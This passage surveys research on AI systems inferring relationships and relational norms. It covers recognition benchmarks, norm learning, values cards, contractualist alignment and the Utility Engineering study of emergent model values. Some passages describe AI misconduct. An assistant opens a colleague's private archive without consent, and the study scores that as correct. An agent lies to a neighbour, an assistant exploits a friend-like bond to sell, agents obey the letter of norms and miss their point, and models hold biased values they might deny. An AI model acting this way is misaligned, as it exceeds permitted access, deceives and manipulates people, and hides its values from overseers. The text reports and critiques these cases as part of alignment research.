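An AI system that infers relationships has to do so from real conversations, where nobody lists the alternatives or says how hungry people are. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models and people could tell from 20-second clips if two people already knew each other. The clips came from 96 pairs, half of them strangers. Every pair discussed the same kind of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic revealed little about their relationship. The study compared 26 AI models with about 90 American raters for each format.

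| Format | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Audio | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

Most models scored close to chance (50%), and only three, all from Google, did reliably better. None of the differences between the best model and the majority vote was statistically reliable, which is unsurprising with only 96 pairs. Seeing the pair as well as hearing them helped people, but the best model score was the same for audio and video.

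The best model for video made different mistakes from the human majority. It recognised 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each other, while the majority vote recognised 74.5% and 70.2%. An assistant with this bias would often treat old friends as if they had just met. The bias is like starting the burrito example with such low odds of intimacy that one shared bite doesn't change the conclusion. This can be reasonable where most pairs are strangers. But Girard and colleagues doubt that the models had learned a realistic base rate, because the models' biases varied widely and some leaned strongly towards "familiar".

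Knowing that two people have met is not enough to tell which relational model they use. *FriendBench* puts friends, relatives, couples and colleagues in the same category, though they may well differ in how they pay for dinner.

*PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides a finer test, using 191 videos of people talking. AI models had to rate how each person saw the relationship on six five-point scales, including equal or unequal power, superficial or intense involvement, and cooperation or competition. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the correct rating 56.9% of the time on one set of videos and 58.9% on the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.7% and 54.7%. Random guessing would score 20%. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

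GPT-5's lead is hard to interpret because GPT-5 also drafted the labels. The researchers checked its drafts and changed about a quarter of them, but they acknowledge that its score may be inflated. The main results don't include a human score for comparison. High scores on unequal power, the scale closest to authority ranking, may only mean that one rating was common enough to guess. GPT-5 scored 73.7% on this scale in the second set, but the smallest model in the test scored 72.0%, despite averaging 30% over all six scales.

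Zhang and colleagues also checked whether models rely on words that reveal a role, such as "father" or "boss". When they removed these words from the transcripts, an open Qwen model's accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points on one set and 4.2 on the other. The model was therefore using other clues as well, although its accuracy with transcripts alone was already low, at 31% and 38%.

A system that has recognised a relationship still needs to know the local rules for it. Bangla has three words for "you". Speakers use *apni* for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* for peers and other familiar people, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. The wrong word can be insulting even if the rest of the sentence is correct. For *BANGLASOCIALBENCH*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,719 questions about forms of address, kinship and social customs in Bangladesh and put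 them to 12 AI models, none among the newest.

Accuracy ranged from 46.2% to 81.2% on forms of address, from 31.9% to 92.5% on kinship and from 42.8% to 86.7% on customs. Two native speakers labelled each question independently and usually agreed, but the main results don't include human accuracy for comparison. Most questions describe the relationship directly, for example as a mother talking to her teenage son. A wrong answer to one of these usually means the model misapplied the rule rather than misread the relationship.

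When most models chose the wrong word for "you", it was too polite far more often than too familiar. The errors were concentrated in informal settings and when an older person was speaking to a younger one. A model might therefore have a mother address her son as she would a government official. Sijan and colleagues suspect that the models learned mostly from formal Bangla text.

The annotators accepted two words for 157 of the 590 questions about "you", because a speaker could reasonably choose either. The researchers could measure the probabilities that six of the models assigned to each word. In five of those models, the most probable word typically had a probability close to 100% on these questions, the same as on questions with only one right answer.

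## Learning norms, reasons and agreements

Standard value learning records what people choose, such as a woman's choice to carry her neighbour's sofa for free. But she also follows rules, has reasons, and would agree to some arrangements and not others. Researchers have proposed ways to learn such rules, reasons and agreements directly.

### Learning rules from what others do

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built software agents that learn a community's unwritten rules as a newcomer would, by watching others. The agents live in a simulated orchard and earn rewards by eating apples. Apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes more polluted, and each agent has its own marked territory.

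A norm in this system is a rule that classifies everything an agent has done so far as compliant or a violation. Prohibitions forbid certain effects, such as moving onto apples in someone else's territory. Obligations have a trigger and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the cleaner's role must clean it within 20 steps. The learner starts with 68 candidate rules and considers each unlikely. It assumes everyone else knows the real rules and usually obeys them.

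The learner updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule as it watches other agents, and it learns most when they pass up something they want. In an example with invented numbers, the learner starts with a 5% probability that taking apples from other agents' land is forbidden. It then sees a hungry agent walk past such an apple, which would happen 90% of the time if the rule existed and 20% of the time if it didn't. The probability rises to 19%, and after four such observations in total it is 96%.

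An agent's reward is what it gets for itself minus the expected penalty for breaking rules. If an apple is worth 3 points, a violation carries a penalty of 10 and the agent is 80% sure of the rule, taking the apple is worth 3 − 8 = −5 points. The norm is one more term in a utility function, but the learner finds it by inferring which rules everyone follows instead of fitting separate preferences to each agent.

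In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It picked up most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from trial and punishment need millions. By the end it was confident of 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it was confident of were real. Some of the false ones were near-copies of real rules with a different pollution threshold. Others arose by chance. For example, the agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% polluted, and it concluded that moving was forbidden above that level.

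The learner also missed a real duty. The farmer owed the cleaner apples but had to chase the cleaner to hand them over, and often failed. After 300 steps the learner gave this duty a probability of only 40%. A learner that only counts compliance can't distinguish a debt that is hard to settle from no debt at all. This is a serious weakness for learning human values, because equality matching and market pricing depend on debts, and people don't always settle them.

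Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also let newcomers gradually replace the older agents. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the agents forgot their obligations even when they lived for 600. Three learners that started without any experienced agents converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose.

### Norms at a crossing

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied norms between people. They had 96 participants play 3,456 rounds of a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car heading for the same crossing. The first to cross earns 50 points, and players lose points for changing speed. In a collision, the driver loses 100 points and the pedestrian loses 150.

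In the good rounds, unlike the bad ones, the outcome became predictable early, one player yielded while the other went ahead, and the player with the advantage usually crossed first. To measure yielding, the researchers scored each player with an angle from 0° (caring only about one's own progress) to 90° (caring only about the other's). In good rounds the two players' angles added up to about 90°, such as 15° and 75°.

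Yang and colleagues described these features in prompts for language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the models' decisions. When these networks played with people, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with networks based on a plain prompt, and 43% higher than when two people played together. But most of this gain didn't require the three features, since a prompt that simply put avoiding collisions first came within about 12% of the same score.

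In a supplementary experiment, the researchers turned the features into reward terms. They trained one agent on the task reward alone and another on the task reward plus penalties for unpredictable outcomes and for angles that didn't add up to 90°, and a bonus for raising both players' expected scores. By the end of training, the estimated probability of a collision was about 15% for the first agent and 5% for the second. The second agent's reward also put twice as much weight on avoiding collisions, so the norm terms may not explain the whole difference.

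Yang and colleagues argue that optimised reward functions alone can't fully reveal norms, but their experiment suggests that a reward function can express norms once someone knows which terms to include. The researchers found those terms by comparing rounds, so the agent didn't have to. The terms also describe smooth traffic better than fair treatment. For example, if a driver bullies a pedestrian who gives way at once, the outcome is still predictable and the angles still add up to 90°.

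### Reading a community that changes

A learner that correctly identified every rule in the orchard would still be wrong once the rules changed. In *Alignment is social*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that developers should give AI systems normative competence rather than a fixed list of norms. Normative competence is a general ability to work out what a community currently accepts and predict how it will judge something new. People who move to another country use this ability to learn unfamiliar rules by observation.

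One of her examples is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its training never involved vases. People paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though their contracts don't mention vases, because they can imagine their employer docking their pay or their neighbours thinking they are idiots.

Hadfield thinks researchers pay too much attention to whether people comply with norms and too little to what people punish. Watching for punishment could correct the orchard learner's mistake about debts. If the cleaner complained whenever the farmer failed to pay, the learner could infer that a duty to pay existed even though the farmer rarely paid. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left punishment out of their experiments but say their framework could include it as evidence that a norm exists.

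In Hadfield's view, a system also has to know whose judgement a group treats as authoritative, whether that is a supreme court, a council of elders or co-workers discussing a colleague who left the milk out. It can't rely on asking which rules would be useful, because communities also have what she calls silly rules, which don't directly affect anyone's welfare but help keep the whole system of norms stable.

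One listener asked whether preference training could simply extract people's existing picture of these institutions. Hadfield agreed that people have such a picture, but said that it keeps changing, as it did with mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic, so a system has to keep observing. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of her talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, also proposes juries to oversee how AI models behave. Some oversight seems necessary, because a system that is good at inferring rules from punishment will learn a community's cruel rules as easily as its kind ones. The experiments Hadfield described, with newcomer agents that pay special attention to punishment, were still under way.

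### Inferring values from other values

A learner can find out from norms what people expect of one another, but not why a particular person wants something. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people value many things they never get to show in their behaviour. For example, he is sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as staying healthy.

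His proposal extends Bayesian theory of mind, which explains people's actions by their beliefs and desires. It explains values in the same way, since people value some things because they expect them to lead to others. The value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the other outcomes x that o affects

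Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o doesn't occur. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 points to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks a vaccination lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 points to her, even if she gets nothing else out of it.

The inference also works in reverse. Given Miriam's beliefs and the 15 points that the vaccination is worth to her, a learner can work out that she values the flu at −100 points. It can then predict that she would value skipping a party full of sick guests at 10 points, if she thinks skipping it would halve her 20% risk of catching the flu. A learner that took vaccination to be rewarding in itself couldn't make this prediction, and might also predict that she would want the vaccine even if she were immune.

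The same method could help with the neighbour who refuses 20 dollars for carrying a sofa. If she refuses because she thinks payment would turn a friendship into a business deal, but a bottle of wine would not, she will probably accept the wine. To predict this, a learner first needs to know what cash and wine mean to her, and Fiske's modes and their implementation rules are a theory of these meanings.

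De Font-Reaulx argues that a plain utility function can't represent that someone values one thing because of another. His own formula still calculates expected value, but adds a causal model of how outcomes are connected. A chain of reasons also has to end somewhere, and if Fiske is right that people want relationships partly for their own sake, some chains will end with a relationship. A learner would have to get the value of that relationship from another source.

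De Font-Reaulx hasn't tested the proposal experimentally. He also acknowledges that it has a problem with false beliefs. For example, if someone wants to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless, it isn't clear whether an AI system should help him get cigarettes.

### Asking people for their reasons

A learner could also ask people what matters to them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice and considers part of living well. When a woman picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, she may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second counts as a value, because it concerns something she cares about beyond getting dinner.

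Their method begins with a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as how to handle disobedient children. A language model interviews participants about what the answer should take into account and about choices they have made. It condenses each interview into a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in a particular context. Value A is wiser than value B if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, for instance because A also covers what was important about B. These judgements form a moral graph, in which each link leads from a less wise value to a wiser one in a particular context.

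One of the questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A participant might start with a slogan such as "pro-choice", but the interview is meant to draw out what they would actually pay attention to. The values participants described included helping the girl make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and helping her find more experienced people in her life. Political opponents may be able to respect both values.

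Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others didn't judge their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers hadn't decided in advance who counted as an expert.

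These figures show that people liked the process, but not how an AI system would behave if it followed the graph, because the researchers left training a model to future work. The language model conducting the interviews may also influence the results, since a participant who struggles to put a value into words may accept whatever it suggests.

Unlike in Christiano and colleagues' method, people compare values instead of finished answers, and the context is part of the data. This avoids some of the averaging that happens when a learner pools choices from friends and business acquaintances. But participants have to describe the right contexts. If nobody mentions that the advice is for a sister, the graph can't support different advice for her than for a customer.

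### What utilities and plain text lack

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) class values cards as thick models of value, which are structured representations that separate lasting values and norms from passing preferences and keep their social context. The name comes partly from "thick description" in anthropology.

They have two main objections to utility functions and preference rankings. The first is that these mix values with other influences on choice. A man who puts his career before his family looks the same in the data whether he is ambitious or giving in to pressure, and people's addiction to scrolling a feed can be mistaken for a wish for connection. The second, which Sotala shares, is that a ranking leaves out people's reasons, for example that honesty matters because it makes trust possible. They concede that a utility function could encode such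 reasons, but only with impractically many states.

Many developers now describe values in plain text, for example in a written constitution for a language model. Edelman and colleagues object that arbitrary text doesn't commit anyone to a view of what a value is or how values fit together. Political slogans can pass for values, and vague principles fail in new situations. For instance, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming a slur.

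These complaints count against particular kinds of text more than against text in general. A sentence can give a reason, and values cards are themselves short texts, with a fixed format that makes people supply details they might otherwise leave out. Separating a value from an addiction also requires a judgement about what is good for someone. Edelman and colleagues criticise economists for importing such judgements when correcting preferences for mistakes, but a thick model needs them too, though it makes them explicit. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

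### Approximating an agreement

People can disagree about values and still accept the same arrangement. Contractualists in moral philosophy look for principles that the affected people would agree to under fair conditions. Because working this out takes a lot of effort, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement, using simple methods for ordinary cases and more demanding ones when a case is unusual and the stakes are high.

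In one example, a wealthy stranger offers Hank a million dollars to replace one flower in his neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. The neighbour can't be reached, and the offer expires today. A rule against interfering with other people's property forbids the swap, but if the neighbour could negotiate, he would almost certainly agree in return for some of the money.

Levine and colleagues suggest that one way to measure how good an agreement is is to multiply together each person's gain in utility compared with having no agreement. A plain sum of preferences would add the gains instead. To compare the two, suppose that utility equals dollars and the flower is worth 10 dollars to the neighbour.

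| What Hank does | Hank's gain | Neighbour's gain | Sum | Would both agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the offer | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing to agree to |
| Swaps the flower and keeps everything | 1,000,000 | −10 | 999,990 | No |
| Swaps it and pays the neighbour 100 | 999,900 | 90 | 999,990 | Yes |
| Swaps it and pays the neighbour 500,005 | 499,995 | 499,995 | 999,990 | Yes |

The sum of utilities is the same for all three versions of the swap, so it gives Hank no reason to pay his neighbour. An agreement has to leave everyone better off, so Hank can't keep all the money, and the product of utilities is highest when both gain 499,995 dollars. Both approaches require a utility function for each person, but they combine these functions differently.

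To save effort, a system can simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule that stands in for earlier agreements. A rule works well until the situation changes. A town may ban noise after 10 p.m., but the ban loses its point on New Year's Eve if every affected neighbour has been invited to the party and consented. Levine and colleagues would choose the method with the highest expected product of gains after subtracting the effort of using it. This requires measuring the product and the effort in the same unit. Measuring Hank's utility in cents instead of dollars would make the product 100 times as large, and methods that take more effort would seem more worthwhile.

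The researchers tested four AI models from 2025 on 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In half the stories, breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone. In the other half, it would do serious harm for a small benefit. When the prompt told the models to follow rules, they used little computation but did badly on the low-harm stories. When it told them to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always right but wrote the most text. When it let them choose the method, their accuracy and effort were both in between.

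But the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on mutual benefit, and the negotiation prompt told the models to aim for it. The high accuracy therefore shows that the models followed instructions, not that people would accept the results. The stories also don't distinguish reaching an agreement from adding up the benefits and harms, since both would give the same answers.

In one story, an assistant can save a project by opening a work email in the private archive of an employee called Chloe, who can't be reached. Saving the project would earn the whole team bonuses and secure Chloe's own job. The correct answer was to open the email, because she would agree. The real Chloe might have a reason to refuse that the simulated Chloe lacks, such as messages about her health in the same folder.

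Under the prompt that let models choose, they negotiated only when a case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. They were therefore most likely to override a rule when a mistake would do the most harm. The prompt also told them to assume their decision wouldn't set a precedent, which is unrealistic for an assistant that thousands of offices use. Levine and colleagues include real negotiation among their methods, but the models in the experiment had to answer yes or no.

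### Two appointments and three patients

An AI agent has to decide who gets a clinic's last two appointments for tomorrow. The doctor's brother has a bad back, a stranger has an infected cut, and a client needs a travel vaccine. The client pays for a plan that promises next-day appointments.

An agent like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's would watch the receptionists. If they often turn away the doctor's relatives in favour of sicker strangers, despite wanting to please the doctor, the agent should infer a rule that the sickest go first. If the clinic often breaks its promise to paying clients, the agent may conclude that there is no promise, as it did with the farmer's debt. Hadfield's agent would also notice that clients complain when the clinic breaks its promise. It would look for reactions to relatives who jump the queue, and for any change in what patients accept.

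An agent using de Font-Reaulx's method would look for the reason each person wants to come tomorrow. If the client isn't flying for another three weeks, an appointment on Friday protects her just as well, and the other two can have tomorrow's appointments. But she may care about the broken promise itself, and the agent can't infer this from her travel plans. Yang and colleagues' reward terms don't help much here, because the three patients aren't adjusting to one another's movements.

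With a moral graph, the agent would rely on what patients and staff said in interviews. Patients and staff might judge it wiser to consider who will get worse by waiting than who has been coming longest. They might put promises first in one context and urgency in another. The graph doesn't specify how to choose if urgency and promises both rank highest. The weights that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn for each agent would settle this, but then enough loyalty to the brother could outweigh the stranger's infection.

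Levine and colleagues' agent would normally follow the clinic's booking rule. If the infection looked dangerous, it might simulate a negotiation in which the client accepts Friday and a refund. Maximizing the sum of preferences could also move her to Friday, but would include a refund only if that raised the total. Whether she is owed a refund depends on the baseline from which the agent measures gains. If the baseline is the clinic keeping its promise, she has to be compensated for giving up her place, but if it is having no clinic at all, Friday without a refund is already a gain. Fiske's modes can help set the baseline because they describe what people already owe each other, such as a service someone has paid for.

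| Method | Role of Fiske's modes | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Could shorten the list of candidate rules | Simulated orchard with up to six agents |
| Yang and colleagues | Replaced by three features of good coordination | One game, with 96 people in the main dataset |
| Hadfield | Replaced by a community's own judgements and punishments | Experiments under way |
| de Font-Reaulx | Could say what a payment or gift means, and which relationships people value for their own sake | None |
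| Klingefjord and colleagues | Replaced by contexts and values that people describe | 500 people and three questions, but no trained model |
| Edelman and colleagues | One possible structure for a thick model | A general approach with few implementations |
| Levine and colleagues | Could say what people are owed before they bargain | 240 written stories and four AI models |

None of these methods strictly requires the four modes, and no experiment has compared versions with and without them. Only two tests went much beyond a small or simulated setting, each in one respect. Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed a large sample, and Yang and colleagues' agents played live with people. Neither test involved a decision like the one at the clinic, where the people affected have different relationships with the person the AI system works for.

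The proposals also have overlapping authors. Tan Zhi-Xuan co-wrote the papers on norm learning, thick models and contractualism, as well as the critique of preferentism, and the moral graph paper's three authors all worked on thick models too. The proposals' agreement is therefore unsurprising and provides little independent support for any of them.

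## Which relationship norms an AI system should follow

An AI agent that books a clinic's appointments needs a way to decide whose expectations to act on, even if it can predict what every patient and receptionist expects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the norms that suit its social role, and that the people those norms affect should negotiate them. The booking agent would follow the norms of a good receptionist, so it wouldn't sell places in the queue even if the doctor wanted it to.

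### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current training already works this way, although developers describe it as learning preferences. Annotators who compare two chatbot answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than choosing one for themselves. Their choices are therefore evidence about the standard the system should meet. For example, an annotator who loves gossip should still mark down an answer that reveals a stranger's address.

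A reward function may be enough for a narrow job, but a general-purpose assistant may help the same person with work, shopping and marriage, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the ideal of a good assistant instead. Suppose Nora can't decide between a raise in a distant city and weekly visits to her sister. A good assistant would give her lasting values priority over a hasty request. It wouldn't conclude from her taste for cheap flights that she should take the raise, or pretend to know which life is better. It would also refuse if Nora asked it to read her sister's email, because other people's values matter too.

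An AI system could instead satisfy the preferences Nora would have if she knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when people's preferences change because they learn something. But suppose Nora moves, and after two years her career matters more to her than her sister does. She may be no better informed than before, so the rule doesn't determine whether the system should serve her earlier or later preferences. Serving only her current preferences is also risky, because a system that scores well when she is satisfied could make her want things that are easier to provide.

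### Four functions of a relationship

To follow the norms of a role, a system has to know what people expect of someone in it. The Relational Norms model of Earp and colleagues describes these expectations with four functions that a relationship can serve:

- Care: people help according to need, as in Clark and Mills's communal relationships.
- Transaction: people keep accounts so that each gets a fair return, as in Clark and Mills's exchange relationships.
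- Hierarchy: people with unequal authority coordinate, with one leading responsibly and the other following reasonable instructions.
- Mating: people find and keep sexual partners, and may raise children together.

The norms of a relationship can require or forbid each function, weakly or strongly. Parents owe young children a great deal of care and have authority over them, and nearly every society forbids mating between them. Friends owe each other care and often avoid tracking who owes what. A boss and an employee's relationship combines transaction and hierarchy, and a sexual remark that lovers would welcome is inappropriate between them. Fiske's modes are separate ways to organise an interaction, whereas this model describes every relationship by its position on all four functions.

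The norms of a relationship also depend on place and time. Earp and colleagues contrast neighbours in a rural Chinese farming community, who may look after one another without counting favours, with neighbours in a big-city apartment block, who may owe each other little and even expect each favour to be returned. Doctors have given up some of their authority over patients in recent decades. A system with a fixed list of norms for "neighbour" or "doctor" would therefore be wrong in some places and would eventually go out of date.

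One of their examples shows why an AI system's role matters. A user tells a chatbot that he is lonely, depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests he look for help elsewhere. This reply would be a serious failure in an app that screens people for mental health problems, but it might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor.

### Norms for a machine without needs

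Earp and colleagues assume that current and near-future AI systems have no feelings and therefore no welfare. Many human norms protect both sides of a relationship. On this assumption, some of those norms need to protect only the human when the other side is an AI system.

| Role | What can carry over | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Following instructions politely and refusing harmful ones | It can't take moral responsibility for either |
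| Tutor | Encouraging students and setting them work | Students may defer to its skill, but its authority is doubtful |
| Companion | Patient attention | The user's care benefits nobody, and the attention may stop when payment does |
| Seller | Clear terms and a fair return | The user is really dealing with the company |

A user who spends an evening comforting an AI companion that says it is sad hasn't made anyone feel better, though he may have practised a useful skill. He also can't repay the companion for a favour, because it gains nothing from repayment. If it behaves as if he owes it something, he may give it time, money or personal data that benefit only the company that runs it.

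Earp and colleagues call such relationships layered, because the provider stands behind the AI system. They compare the provider to parents who hire a nanny. The parents pay her, but she cares for the child, and if they had to let her go, good parents would help the child cope. A company has such concern for its users only when doing so is profitable. When an update stopped the companion app Replika from returning sexual advances, some users said the change had really hurt them. In the model's terms, the company had removed mating from the relationship and left care. Unlike a human friend who changes the terms of a friendship, a company can do this to thousands of people at once.

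Experiments can test how far people apply human norms to machines. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* proposes, for example, asking people how important it is for a teacher to support and encourage a student, with a human teacher in one version of the question and an AI teacher in the other. Researchers would repeat this for all four functions and many relationships. If people expected as much support from the AI teacher but thought students owed it less obedience, that would mean they apply the human norms of care to AI teachers but not those of hierarchy.

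This design assumes that human relationships are the right standard. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, gives some reason to doubt that. Participants saw their companions as more than tools but not as human, and some used them alongside a human partner. The study suggests that researchers may need theories of these relationships that don't start from human ones. It also suggests that companions could change what people expect of relationships, especially how available a partner should be. Earp and colleagues mention early evidence of a similar effect in people who had dealt with AI agents and came to expect immediate help from human agents. The norms an AI companion follows may therefore affect people who never use it.

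### Asking a neighbour for help

Suppose a man tells his AI agent to get his neighbour's help with moving on Saturday. Her help is worth 100 dollars to him. The agent estimates a 60% chance that she would agree to help as a favour and an 80% chance that she would agree to do it as a paid job for 20 dollars.

Asking her for a favour has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60 dollars, and offering her 20 dollars for the job has an expected value of 0.8 × (100 − 20) = 64 dollars, so an agent that maximises the preference he stated offers her the money. To make this comparison, the agent needs the two probabilities and the dollar value of her help to him.

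A mode-sensitive agent also considers how each request would affect the relationship. Suppose the two are friends and he loses goodwill worth 30 dollars by offering money, whether or not she accepts. If they hardly know each other, suppose he loses 10 dollars' worth by asking for a morning of free work, because it is an imposition.

| | Friends | Hardly know each other |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a favour | 60 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
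| Offer 20 dollars | 64 − 30 = 34 | 64 |

This agent should ask for a favour if it thinks the probability that they are friends is above 35%. If the probability is 50%, asking for the favour is worth 55 dollars on average and making the offer is worth 49 dollars. If the agent first asked the man how well he knows her, it could choose the better request in each case and expect 62 dollars, so the question is worth 7 dollars to him.

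The mode-sensitive agent has to know much more, including the local rules for neighbours, and it needs some idea of whether she sees the relationship as he does. If she helped him last month and he hasn't returned the favour, an offer to help her next weekend may be better than either request. The agent also needs to know what he wants the relationship to become, since he may prefer to keep it businesslike.

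Even the simpler agent may struggle to get reliable numbers. Many agents ask a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for something, then fit a utility function to the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) tested six language models on choices of flights, apartments and hotels. The estimates had large, persistent inconsistencies, so no single utility function could reproduce them. In the first calculation, the paid job beats the favour by only 4 dollars, so an agent with such estimates might reverse the order just by asking for them differently.

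Both agents maximise a utility that doesn't protect the neighbour. Suppose the agent could raise the probability that she agrees to help for free to 90% by falsely telling her that the man has a bad back. The lie would be worth 90 dollars, more than any honest request. An agent with the norms of a good assistant wouldn't tell it, because she is entitled to the truth whatever her help is worth to him. A large enough penalty for lying would also prevent the lie, but someone has to decide to include that penalty in the utility.

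It may also matter who makes the request. Earp and colleagues point out that attention from an AI system is less of a costly signal than attention from a person, because the system has so much of it. For the same reason, a request sent by an agent may seem less sincere than one the man makes at her door. The agent may do best to remind him to ask her in person.

### Existing norms and justified norms

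People can follow terrible norms. Fiske and Rai argued in 2014 that people often regard violence as moral, and many people who enforce caste or exclude outsiders also think they are doing right. An AI agent that learns how to behave from landlords who turn away tenants from low castes will learn to turn them away too.

Earp and colleagues say that their model describes what people expect and doesn't show that the expectations are right. Their recommendations rely on separate assumptions about benefits and harms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on agreement among the people affected, which the contractualist methods of Levine and colleagues try to approximate. Tenants from low castes, for example, would have good reason to reject the landlords' rule.

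But people who have lived under a rule all their lives may have stopped objecting to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves note that preferences adapt to what is available. The landlords are also in a stronger position in any real negotiation, since they can leave a flat empty for a month more easily than a family can go without one. Agreement therefore seems to need some limits that nobody can bargain away, such as a ban on discrimination, and the case for those limits has to come from moral argument or law.

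Learning preferences instead of norms has the same problem. The landlord's preferences come from the same caste system, and so do the low expectations of the family he turns away. An agent that satisfied both would leave the discrimination in place. The objection applies to any system that takes its values from people as they are, but it applies especially to the relational view, which requires the system to take existing relationships seriously.

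People can also disagree about which norms apply. The man may think of his neighbour as a friend while she thinks of him as someone she once sold a lamp to. People usually handle this by tentatively finding out how the other person sees the relationship. An agent could do the same by suggesting that he ask whether she is free on Saturday and let her bring up terms. This works less well when one side profits from the confusion, as may happen when a lonely user believes he has a friend but the company sees him as a subscriber. Earp and colleagues suggest that companies may need to state the terms more explicitly than people usually do with one another, including what the companies gain from users' data and attention.

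### Posing as a friend

An AI system that understands relationships can use them against people. Suppose a shopping assistant listens to a woman's worries about her mother for months, then recommends an expensive care plan "because I know how much she means to you". The woman would compare prices in a shop, but she might take the assistant's advice as she would a friend's, and feel mean for asking whether it earns a commission.

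McGraw and colleagues' experiments on organisations suggest that this works best on people who aren't thinking about the seller's motives. *Be My Assistant or My Partner?* studies how presenting an AI system as an assistant or a partner affects consumers' intentions to behave sustainably. That aim is harmless, but a seller could use the same knowledge to sell care plans.

Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma for AI companions. If the system keeps reminding users that it is a paid service, they may feel hurt that it doesn't really care about them. Without reminders, they may tell it things they would tell only someone who cared about their interests. The argument is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how often reminders hurt people or how much more users reveal without them.

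A defender of the relational view can reply that the same knowledge can also be used to state what is wrong: the shopping assistant invites the trust that belongs to care while it acts for a seller. A norm could forbid any system from presenting itself in one mode while acting in another, and inspectors could check conversations for this. A rule against false statements wouldn't be enough, because everything the assistant told the woman might be true. But even with a better theory of relationships, the company would still have a financial reason to break the norm.

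A system may also follow the letter of a norm and miss its point. An agent with a rule against paying friends might send a neighbour a 20-dollar gift card instead. An AI seller required to disclose its commission might do so in a line nobody reads. Earp and colleagues warn that an AI system can do harm through actions that its programmed limits technically permit. Broad ideals, such as being a good neighbour, leave fewer loopholes than lists of rules, but someone then has to judge whether the system has lived up to them. If developers train the system on those judgements, they reward it for whatever looks neighbourly to the judges.

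### Whether language models have their own utilities

So far, developers have seemed free to choose what a system acts on. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models already have value systems that nobody chose. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave each outcome a range of utilities, in the shape of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is

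P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. If both variances are 8, it does so only 60% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models' preferences violated transitivity in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

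Some of the values Mazeika and colleagues found were alarming. They fitted a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten lives in the country with the lower b count as much as one life in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

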